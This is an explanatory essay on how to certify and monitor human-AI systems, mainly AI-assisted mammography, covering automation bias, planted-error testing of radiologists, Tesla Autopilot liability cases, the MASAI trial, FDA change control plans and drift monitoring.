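In the US, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to strengthen the checks on drivers who use Autopilot, its system for steering, accelerating and braking within a lane. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi has asked regulators to do more. He cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether regulators had tested the safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera or the driver wears sunglasses or a hat. The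 videos suggest that some drivers can get past the monitoring, though they cannot show how common this is. Drivers may also learn how little they need to do to stop the reminders.

A hospital could log how long readers spend on each scan and whether they open the patient's previous one. The logs would help detect the weak form of automation bias but would miss the strong form, in which the reader has seen the contrary evidence. A reader could also easily get around the logging by opening last year's scan and closing it again.

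### Planting known errors

Airports test screeners more directly, using software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. If the screener stops the bag, a message explains that the threat was a test. If not, the software records and reports a miss. Screeners get immediate feedback, and supervisors get a record of each person's performance during real shifts.

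A hospital would have to plant wrong advice, because it wants to know how readers respond to it. It could attach wrong marks to old scans whose correct reading is known and mix them into the day's work. These patients already have a diagnosis, so a reader who accepted a wrong mark would not harm anyone. The hospital would need to keep the planted scans out of the patients' records and out of the data for training the next version. Planting errors would test for both forms of automation bias, because the hospital would measure the reader's final decision.

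The main cost is time. To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly this many planted errors:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

Estimating the careful reader's catch rate of 42% with a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 94 planted errors. If one scan in 100 has a planted error, the reader has to read 9,400 scans, which takes 188 working days at 50 scans a day.

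By then the result may no longer describe the reader. Someone who was careful in January and reliant on the tool by September would get a score in between, and the developer might have replaced the model in the meantime. Planting five errors per 100 scans would cut the time to about 38 days, but it would take up more of the reader's day and might make them unusually suspicious of the tool, in which case the test would overstate their normal catch rate. Pooling ten readers' results would cut the time to about 19 days, but would give only their average, which could hide one reader who accepts everything.

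The hospital can act sooner if it only wants to detect a collapse in a reader's catch rate. Suppose it plants 10 errors in 1,000 scans, which takes 20 working days, and investigates any reader who catches fewer than two. This would flag about 88% of reliant readers, whose catch rate is 6%, and about 4% of careful ones. Over 11 such tests, or roughly a working year, the hospital would wrongly flag about a third of its careful readers at least once. A low score should therefore lead to a longer test before anyone loses a qualification.

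A high catch rate is not enough either. In the earlier example, a reader who ignored the tool would catch 60% of its errors, compared with 42% for the careful reader. But their overall accuracy would be only 82.5%, compared with 90.2%. If qualification depended only on catching planted errors, readers would have a reason to override the tool too often, so the hospital would also need to check how they respond when the tool's mark is right.

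Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. The hospital can use mistakes that biopsies have already exposed, but it cannot plant a kind of mistake that nobody has discovered. In some jobs it isn't safe to plant errors. A carmaker cannot make a car swerve on a public road to see whether the driver reacts, so it would have to use a simulator or a test track, where drivers know that someone is watching.

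### Blame without control

The main objection to relying on the operator is that organisations give people a duty they cannot perform and then blame them for failing. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

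A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 had some of these features. A self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also faulted Uber for doing too little about complacency among its drivers. Such complacency is predictable when someone is asked to watch a car that nearly always drives itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

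In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. The promise of oversight can then reassure the public about a faulty algorithm and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

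Defenders of the operator's role can reply that somebody must still have the authority to reject the software's recommendation, because otherwise accountability can come only after the harm. A committee that reviews the hospital's results every three months cannot stop a radiologist's patient from going home today. The patient also cannot get an explanation if everyone involved was only following the software.

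That reply is persuasive only if the operator has the means to refuse as well as the authority. A radiologist who reads 50 scans in an eight-hour day has less than ten minutes for each one. If the hospital buys the tool to double that number, each scan gets less than five. The hospital also makes refusal harder if it lets the radiologist accept a mark with one click but requires a written justification for every override. A low catch rate in those conditions may be due more to the job than to the radiologist.

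A fair guarantee about operators would therefore include their working conditions, such as the number of cases per day, access to earlier scans, and freedom to override without a penalty. The hospital controls those conditions, so it should be responsible. Article 26 partly does this by requiring deployers to provide authority and support as well as training. But it sets no figure for any of them, and Green's demand for evidence would still apply.

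### How courts and legislators divide responsibility

Courts have to assign blame even when the operator and the machine both contributed to the harm. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

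Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, the plaintiffs blamed the absence of three features: limits on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The camera would have monitored the operator live. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the judge had already rejected Tesla's argument that only the driver was to blame. She held that a reasonable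 jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could turn it on where it was not designed to work, including on the kind of road where the crash happened.

Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber's brief argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that everyone knows drivers must watch the road. It adds that the missing features were not standard in 2019 and that the plaintiffs identified no car from that year that would have prevented the crash. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports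 that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million.

McGee could have done what the system required of him just by leaving the phone on the floor, so he is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone. But a manufacturer can foresee that some drivers will look away from a car that steers itself, and can design for it. The jury divided responsibility between McGee and the manufacturer rather than treating his mistake as a complete excuse for the design. The appeal may depend on the separate question of whether the missing features made a 2019 car legally defective.

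The EU's new Product Liability Directive divides responsibility differently. It treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

The directive also requires courts to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether a product is defective. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from something still within its control, such as a software update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification. Under the directive's preamble, continuous learning can count as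 such a modification.

Suppose the hospital's tool keeps learning from its readers under the manufacturer's control and gradually starts to miss small tumours. The manufacturer could not escape liability by proving that the version it originally sold was safe. If the tool was defective, the manufacturer could not pay the patient less because a radiologist had accepted the wrong mark. It might be able to recover some of the money from the radiologist or the hospital under national law, but the patient would not have to wait for them to settle that dispute. In the Florida case, by contrast, the $42.6 million in compensation covers only Tesla's share of the responsibility.

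Operators who are themselves injured get less protection. If a driver's carelessness helped cause the crash, a court applying the directive can reduce or refuse the driver's compensation. The court would then have to decide how much attention it could reasonably expect from someone whose car had steered itself safely for years.

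## The case for certifying the team

After a screening scan, a radiologist sees the model's mark and decides whether to call the patient back or clear her. If the patient is wrongly cleared, it makes little difference to her whether the model missed the tumour or the radiologist dismissed a correct warning. The guarantee that matters most to her is a bound on errors in the final decisions.

Separate tests of the model and the radiologist can't supply that bound. In the earlier worked example, the model is right on 90% of scans and the reader, working alone, on 82.5%. Suppose the hospital knows both figures exactly, and the reader's accuracy on the scans the model gets wrong. The team's accuracy could still be as low as 76.5%, if the reader rejects every right mark and accepts every wrong one, or as high as 96%, if the reader does the opposite. Where it falls in that range depends on the reliance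 rates r1 and r0, which nobody can measure until the reader and the model work together. So even a planted-error test of one radiologist is a test of a small team, made up of that radiologist and one version of the tool.

### Who holds this view

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's report on military uses of AI, treats a team's performance as more than the sum of its members' performances. The committee judged that a human-AI team will outperform both the person alone and the AI alone only if people can predict what the system will do, trust it appropriately, decide accurately with its input and control it in time. A test on stored scans does not measure any of these conditions.

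The committee describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The researchers discovered the obstacles only by going there.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling an AI system a teammate because the word may mislead users about what the system can do. He prefers terms such as "supertool". The committee kept the word "teammate" but rejected the idea that teammates must have equal authority or responsibility. The dispute matters little for certification, since a radiologist using a supertool still makes decisions that someone can check.

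Medical regulators have adopted the team view as a principle. In 2021, the British regulator MHRA drew up ten principles with the FDA and Health Canada, the seventh of which focuses on the performance of the human-AI team, according to MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), from IMDRF, an international forum of regulators, restates that principle. The new wording calls for assessing the team where people will use the device, "rather than just the device in isolation", and mentions over-reliance and foreseeable misuse. These guiding principles don't set a required sample size or pass mark. A draft from April, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), builds on them.

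Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) make the most ambitious proposal in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*. Under their "system view", regulators would evaluate both the product and everything around it, including the staff who enter the data, the doctors who respond to the output and the insurers who pay. For example, a regulator might approve a tool on the understanding that doctors can overrule it. If an insurer then pays only for what the tool recommends, doctors will rarely overrule it.

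Another of their examples adapts a case from an FDA discussion paper. Software monitors a patient's vital signs and alerts a doctor when the patient is about to become unstable. The maker retrains it, and the new version alerts doctors 15 minutes earlier with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The new version would do better in a test of the software alone. But doctors who respond to an alert and find nothing wrong yet may begin to take the alerts less seriously, and patients could end up worse off.

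Something similar may have happened with an earlier generation of mammography software, which the US government encouraged through Medicare payments in the early 2000s. Gerke and colleagues cite a study that found doctors did no better with the software, and in some ways did worse, because of how they interacted with it.

### Whether the team has to beat its members

A patient usually can't check a diagnosis. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that it is reasonable to accept one when a reliable process produced it. For them, the process is the person and the AI working together under a fixed procedure. A record of complementarity, which usually means that the team beats both the person and the model alone, is evidence that this process is reliable.

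They don't consider complementarity proof that a team performs well, because a team can do better than a poor human and a poor model each do alone and still be poor. Complementarity isn't necessary for good performance either. A doctor who always followed a perfect model would never be wrong, even though no team can beat that model. An old record of complementarity can also become irrelevant as users learn or the model is updated. They therefore advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement.

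The worked example supports that advice. When the model is 80% accurate, the reader working alone is also right 80% of the time and the careful team is right 84.8% of the time, so the team achieves complementarity. When the model is 95% accurate, the careful team is right 92.8% of the time. That is better for patients, but the team no longer achieves complementarity because the model alone is more accurate.

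Complementarity is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which teams frequently beat people working alone but, on average, did not beat the better of the person and the AI, and did significantly worse on prediction tasks. This is a good reason to test teams, since combining two capable members can make the result worse. It is also a reason to test the model alone, since it may sometimes do better than the team.

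### How to test a team

The cheapest method is a reader study, in which radiologists read a set of stored scans with and without the model. The researchers already know the right answers, so they can see at once whether the model helps. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, describes one in which readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) rose from 83% to 86% with AI, and their specificity (the share of healthy scans they cleared) from 77% to 79%. They took about two and a half minutes per case either way.

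These readers raised false alarms on more than a fifth of the healthy scans, while radiologists in the Swedish trial described below did so on only 1.5%. Readers may behave differently in a reader study because it usually contains far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and no patient has a biopsy because of a false alarm. Reader studies are therefore better evidence that a model can help than of how much it will help in a clinic.

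To detect changes in reliance that accuracy hides, Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes a set of measures based on logs of what people do with the AI's advice:

- **Team gain** compares the team with the person alone and with the AI alone.
- **Accept-on-wrong** counts how often people go along with wrong advice.
- **Changed-to-wrong** counts how often people give up a right answer after seeing the AI's.
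- **Error recovery** covers cases in which the AI helps people correct their own mistakes.
- **Reliance slope** shows how strongly acceptance depends on whether the advice is right.

A simple version of the last measure is r1 − r0, which in the worked example is 40 percentage points for the careful reader and 5 for the reliant one. Lee also wants to know whether skills last and carry over to new versions of the model. The National Academies add the time a person needs to take back control when the automation reaches its limits.

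Measuring changed-to-wrong and error recovery requires a record of the first answer, which doesn't exist for much real work. Lee also leaves open which measures work across fields and when a user counts as ready.

To find out whether patients benefit, researchers can assign them at random to the team or to ordinary care, then track their outcomes. This takes much longer, but it can reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time.

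### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is probably the best example. In the control group, two radiologists read every woman's mammogram without AI, which is the normal practice in Sweden (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, they read the images first without the program's marks on suspicious areas and then with them. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk, except for obvious false positives, but they made the final decision.

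Sixteen radiologists at a single hospital unit did all the reading. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. Because the same people worked in both groups, a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the results. However, habits formed with the AI could have carried over into sessions without it.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some grow after the scan, and others were visible but missed. Counting them partly makes up for the missing ground truth on patients whom the team sent home.

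The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the workload and detection results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers in the final publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
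|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The team with AI found 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings, and the false-positive rate did not rise significantly.

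For interval cancers, the researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the team narrowly met that standard. But the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the reduction non-significant.

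The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while the number of interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round without harm from the delay, and some might never have caused harm. But 53 of the 76 were invasive. The others were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of those were high-grade. Overdiagnosis is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89.

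The MASAI trial tested how radiologists work with an AI program as much as it tested the program itself. Lång and colleagues tried to use the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high-risk.

The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the program's ratings. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the program put 490 examinations in its highest-risk category. The radiologists recalled only 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have sent another 301 women for further tests, though it might also have caught some cancers that the radiologists missed.

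The trial can't show how much each part of the arrangement contributed, because the AI group had risk scores, marks on the images and fewer second readers all at once. A hospital that adopted the program but ignored the rule about who reads what would be using a team that MASAI did not test.

Other trials have tested different teams. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, AI support for a single radiologist raised detection by 13.8%. The review pools these results with MASAI's but advises against using the combined figure, because the three trials addressed different questions.

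ScreenTrustCAD also found that AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists at detecting cancer, which complicates the case for certifying the team. If that held for interval cancers too, a hospital would have good reason to consider certifying the model and removing the radiologists.

### Why the best model may not make the best team

Building the most accurate model and giving doctors all the information it identifies as useful does not always produce the best team. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why. In the paper's model, an algorithm chooses which medical tests a doctor sees, and the doctor uses the results to estimate a patient's risk.

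Suppose there are three tests with true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where a larger weight means a more informative test. The doctor believes that the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The doctor therefore understands test 2 perfectly, slightly overrates test 3 and greatly overrates test 1. The test results are independent of one another and on the same scale, so the average squared error of the doctor's estimate is:

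error = sum of (true weight − believed weight)² for tests shown + sum of (true weight)² for tests hidden

If the algorithm shows only tests 2 and 3, the error is 0 + 0.05² + 0.3² = 0.0925. If it shows all three, the error is 0.5² + 0 + 0.05² = 0.2525. The most informative test adds the most error because the doctor misreads it so badly. With no tests, the error would be only 0.14. An algorithm that ignored the doctor's beliefs would show all three, since that would be best if it were making the estimate itself.

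The answer changes if the doctor learns. Suppose that using a test once is enough to teach the doctor its true weight:

| Tests shown | First patient | Each later patient | Total for two patients | Total for three patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.2725 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 |

Hiding test 1 is better for one or two patients, but showing it is better for three or more. If test 1 is hidden, the doctor never learns what it means, and the error stays at 0.09.

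Slower learning delays the benefit. If each use of a test closed only a tenth of the gap between the doctor's belief and the truth, showing all three would take 14 patients to become worthwhile. Noti and colleagues prove more generally that the best choice shifts towards informative tests as the doctor learns more efficiently or the algorithm gives more weight to future patients.

A short trial and a long one could therefore rank the same two designs differently, even if both were perfectly accurate, so a certificate for a team has to state the period it covers. The first patient also bears the larger error so that later patients can benefit, which is an ethical problem that the total does not show.

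The example is mathematical and assumes that doctors eventually learn the true weights, which requires feedback that radiologists often lack. The main version also assumes that the algorithm has access to both the true weights and the doctor's beliefs.

Trust can create a similar conflict. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) starts from evidence that people lose trust in a model that contradicts them when they feel confident. They may then ignore it when they need help. A model that agrees with them keeps their trust but leaves their mistakes uncorrected.

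In a test with images of dogs and everyday objects, a standard model was right 69.9% of the time, and the team of people and the model was right 69.1% of the time. A model trained to improve the team's decisions was right 65.0% of the time, but its team reached 70.9%. A model trained to agree with people had the lowest team accuracy, 60.7%, which was below the 65.1% that people achieved alone.

Amin and colleagues used data on real people's accuracy and confidence but simulated the team's decisions. They assumed that reliance falls as disagreement rises, so the tradeoff is partly built into the simulation. Their results still show that a buyer who chose the more accurate model could end up with the worse team.

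### What a team certificate has to name

A certificate based on MASAI would cover only Transpara version 1.7.0, one type of mammography machine, and sixteen radiologists at one unit, all but one of whom had more than two years' experience in breast imaging. It would also specify the rule for single and double reading and the period from 2021 to 2022. Under those conditions, it would bound the interval cancer rate at no more than 20% above that of standard double reading. It would not establish whether the result holds for other staff, sites or versions.

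It is less clear who would be responsible for such a guarantee. The manufacturer controls the program, while the hospital controls staffing, training and the reading rule. Either could blame the other if results got worse. The hospital is probably the better choice, because it can change the workflow or stop using the program, but it would need the manufacturer to disclose every update.

Gerke and colleagues write that under a full system of this kind, regulators might have to approve each hospital separately, possibly for specific trained users, and revisit the approval when working conditions changed, even if the model stayed locked. Britain already licenses individual clinics for certain fertility treatments and approves each patient's case. Doing the same for medical AI would cover far more products and require far more information about each hospital. Gerke and colleagues conclude that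 this is beyond what today's regulators can do, and recommend smaller steps, such as more testing with real users, required training, and clinical trials in the settings where hospitals plan to use the product.

A hospital could not easily run its own version of MASAI either. The trial's planned sample was 100,000 women, which gave it at least an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would need ten years to reach that sample, and at the control group's rate it would see only about 18 interval cancers a year. Smaller tests of reliance would be quicker but would give less direct evidence about patients.

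Updates make the problem worse. MASAI's interval cancer results appeared nearly five years after the first woman entered the trial. Lång and colleagues are keeping the mammograms so they can run newer algorithms on them. This will show how a new version scores the same images, but not how the radiologists would have responded to the new scores. The National Academies recommend testing with users before each software update, especially if it changes how people interact with the system.

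A successful test may also change the team that was tested. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show AI-supported reading to be safe, radiologists could come to rely on it too much. Radiologists who use the program now can read that it passed the MASAI trial, while those in the trial did not yet know how it would turn out.

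## The case for certifying how the system is updated and monitored

Most software companies release a new version in less time than the MASAI trial took to report its interval cancers, and radiologists keep learning in the meantime. A certificate for one model, one reader or one team may therefore be out of date by the time a hospital relies on it.

The rule for changing the system and the checks that would reveal harm can stay the same while the system changes. If a regulator certified the rule and the checks, the certificate would still apply to version 9 of the hospital's scan-reading tool. The manufacturer might commit to testing each version on new scans with biopsy results, releasing it only if it passed, and withdrawing it if patients' results crossed a stated limit. The hospital might commit to measuring how its readers respond to each version. Nobody would have to predict what the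 model or the readers will be like in three years. Noorani and colleagues' prediction sets already work this way, since their guarantee comes from the rule that moves the thresholds.

### Changes approved in advance

The US already certifies part of this process. A law passed in December 2022, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, lets a manufacturer change a medical device without a new application if the change follows a plan that the FDA has approved. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three things in the plan:

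- a description of each planned change, including how often it will happen, whether software will make it automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result against set pass marks, and informing users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, one by one and together.

The manufacturer may then retrain the model to make it more accurate, adapt it to other makes of scanner, or tune it for a subgroup of the patients it already covers, but can't change what the device is for.

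One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that alerts intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original version's. A new version that achieves this needs no further FDA review before hospitals use it. But if the retrained software could also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wanted to market it for that purpose, the manufacturer would need to submit a new application, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. The FDA would then review something close to the early alerts that worried Gerke and colleagues.

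The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If a version fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally can't sell the changed device legally.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). It makes recommendations, and FDA staff stressed in a webinar (*Final Guidance*, 2025) that plans are optional. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised plans in all three of its approval routes for devices.

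The guidance is much firmer about testing a version before release than about monitoring it afterwards. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance, but it presents many of the details only as questions for them to consider. These include whether they have a plan to monitor performance in real use, why one is unnecessary if they don't, and whether there will be criteria for returning to an earlier version, "if applicable". The U.S. Code allows but doesn't oblige the FDA to require notification when a device doesn't work as intended under its plan.

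An update plan can also easily leave out the operator. The FDA asks whether tests on stored data are enough or whether users need to try the new version. But a manufacturer that decided stored data were enough could release an update like the one in the earlier example, which made the model more accurate but the careful team less accurate. On those data, the new model would beat both the original and the previous version. The plan would need to include a test with readers to catch the problem.

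### How small losses add up

Approval rules usually allow a small loss in performance, partly because no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal and partly because an update may give up a little sensitivity to avoid many false alarms. But if each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, ten approved updates can add up to a ten-point loss without breaking the rule.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this "bio-creep", a term from drug research, where it can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. The risk is greater for software because a company can produce new versions quickly and cheaply.

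They simulated several approval rules, allowing a margin of five percentage points. In one simulation, each proposed version was slightly worse than the current one on either sensitivity or specificity, in alternation, and better by half as much on the other. In another, the proposals improved for a while, then alternately worsened and improved. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

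| Approval rule | Steady decline | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, and limit total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each version with the original stopped most of the steady decline. This rule did badly in the other simulation because it protected only the original level of performance. Once the software had improved from about 70% to 80%, the rule approved a version that fell back to 72%, because that was still better than the original.

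Using both of the FDA's comparisons would not completely solve this. Suppose the original is 80% accurate, an update raises that to 90%, and the margin is one point. Later versions could fall one point at a time to 79%, and each would pass both tests. The manufacturer could prevent this by comparing each version with every earlier one, as in the last row of the table.

That rule also limits how many bad versions pass by chance. A test that passes a bad version 5% of the time will pass at least one of ten bad versions about 40% of the time, if the tests are independent. Feng and colleagues therefore set a limit on errors over a period and make each test stricter to stay within it.

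The stricter rule delays good updates. When the simulated manufacturer kept proposing large improvements, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run under the strict rule, compared with 79.0% when every version was approved immediately. Sensitivity was almost equal by the end, but patients treated in the meantime would have had weaker software under the strict rule.

A more serious problem for co-adaptation is that the rule relies on a better version staying better. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of versions change over time, the strict rule finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while keeping the original would have given 77.3%. Rankings could change in a hospital because the best version for careful readers may not be the best for those who rely on the system. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval rules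 that work when data change. Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise in which experts review the whole system every couple of years and an automatic rule handles updates in between.

### Separating a better model from an easier test

All these comparisons need test data. If the manufacturer keeps using the same scans, it may end up with a model that does well only on those scans. If it collects new ones, a higher score might mean only that the new scans are easier.

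In April, FDA researchers proposed three measurements to deal with this. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, define them as follows:

learning = new model's score on new data − old model's score on new data

potential = old model's score on old data − old model's score on new data

retention = new model's average score on earlier datasets, with recent ones counting more

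Suppose version 3 of the hospital's tool scored 90% on last year's scans but scores only 84% on this year's, while version 4 scores 91% on this year's. The scans became harder, which lowered version 3's score by 6 points (the potential). Version 4 more than made up for this by scoring 7 points higher than version 3 on the same scans (the learning). The apparent gain always equals learning minus potential, which here is one point.

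Retention shows whether the new model can still do what earlier versions could. In the paper's measure, each dataset counts about 61% as much as the one after it. Low retention matters if the hospital still sees the same kinds of patients. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, warn that retraining can make a model worse at recognising rare conditions or particular groups of patients, a decline that an overall score could easily hide.

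Burgon and colleagues tested the measurements on X-rays, using data that gradually shifted from one group of patients to another. In one experiment, they prevented most of the model from changing during retraining, and its performance slowly fell. Retention stayed fairly steady while learning fell short of potential at every update, which suggested that the model couldn't adapt. In another experiment, where the data changed faster, the model scored best when the test data had become easier. These diagnoses are useful, but the simulations didn't include people reading the X-rays.

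The measurements also depend on correct labels. Suppose the hospital used as labels the decisions of the reliant reader from the earlier example, who had seen version 3's marks. Version 3 would score 98.7%. A new version that never made a mistake would score 89.9%, because the labels repeat many of version 3's errors. Its measured learning would be minus 8.8 points when its true learning was plus 10, so the manufacturer would reject it.

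### When a correct warning looks wrong

Predictions about the future are harder to check than the detection of an existing tumour, because people act on predictions and can change the outcome. If a program warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, and the staff treat the patient successfully, the record shows a warning with no deterioration. Feng and colleagues raise this difficulty for a blood test that predicts cancer risk. The result may change what patients and doctors do, so it might be impossible to measure the outcome the test was supposed to predict.

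In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. A program warns staff about 170 patients, including 80 of those 100. If the staff respond, treatment prevents deterioration in 60 of the 80.

| | Staff respond to warnings | Staff ignore warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by deterioration | 20 of 170 (12%) | 80 of 170 (47%) |
| Deteriorating patients who had a warning | 20 of 40 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
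| Patients who deteriorate | 40 | 100 |

The program is the same in both columns. It appears much more accurate when the staff ignore it, even though 60 more patients deteriorate. A hospital that monitored only the program's accuracy would see the figures improve as its staff stopped paying attention to the program. Retraining on the records from the first column would train the next version to rate the patients who most need flagging as low risk.

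Guan and colleagues divide monitoring methods into those that use correct answers and those that don't. With correct answers, the monitor raises an alarm when accuracy falls too far below its level in the original test. Without them, it checks for changes in the model's inputs or outputs, such as a jump in the share of scans marked suspicious. Monitoring without correct answers is cheaper and faster, but it can't show whether the model is making more mistakes. It would also miss a change in the reader. If a locked model kept receiving the same kinds of scans, its outputs would look normal even after the reader stopped checking them.

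Real drift can look like successful treatment. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predicted kidney injury. The models still ranked patients well by risk, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched how often injuries happened. The review attributes this to changes in how common the injury was and in how it related to the patients' data. In the example above, the program could correctly give the warned patients an average risk of 47%, and only 12% might deteriorate after treatment. The mismatch alone wouldn't show whether the program had become less accurate or the staff had prevented the deterioration.

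### What better monitoring costs

The hospital could start by getting labels from people who haven't seen the model's output, such as pathologists examining biopsies or a panel of radiologists reading the scans without the model's marks. The FDA asks manufacturers what information clinicians had when they set the reference answers, and whether errors in those answers tend to coincide with the device's errors. Independent labeling takes experts' time, especially to find cancers that everyone missed. It also can't show whether a warning saved a patient, since no panel can observe what would have happened without treatment.

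Radiologists could also read a random sample of scans without the model, which would give the developer training labels that the model hadn't influenced. Suppose a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year did this for 500 of them, with two radiologists reading each scan. At the rates in the MASAI trial, it would need about 460 extra readings and find 0.7 fewer cancers at screening. It would find only two or three cancers among the 500, so it would need data from several years or hospitals to learn much about sensitivity.

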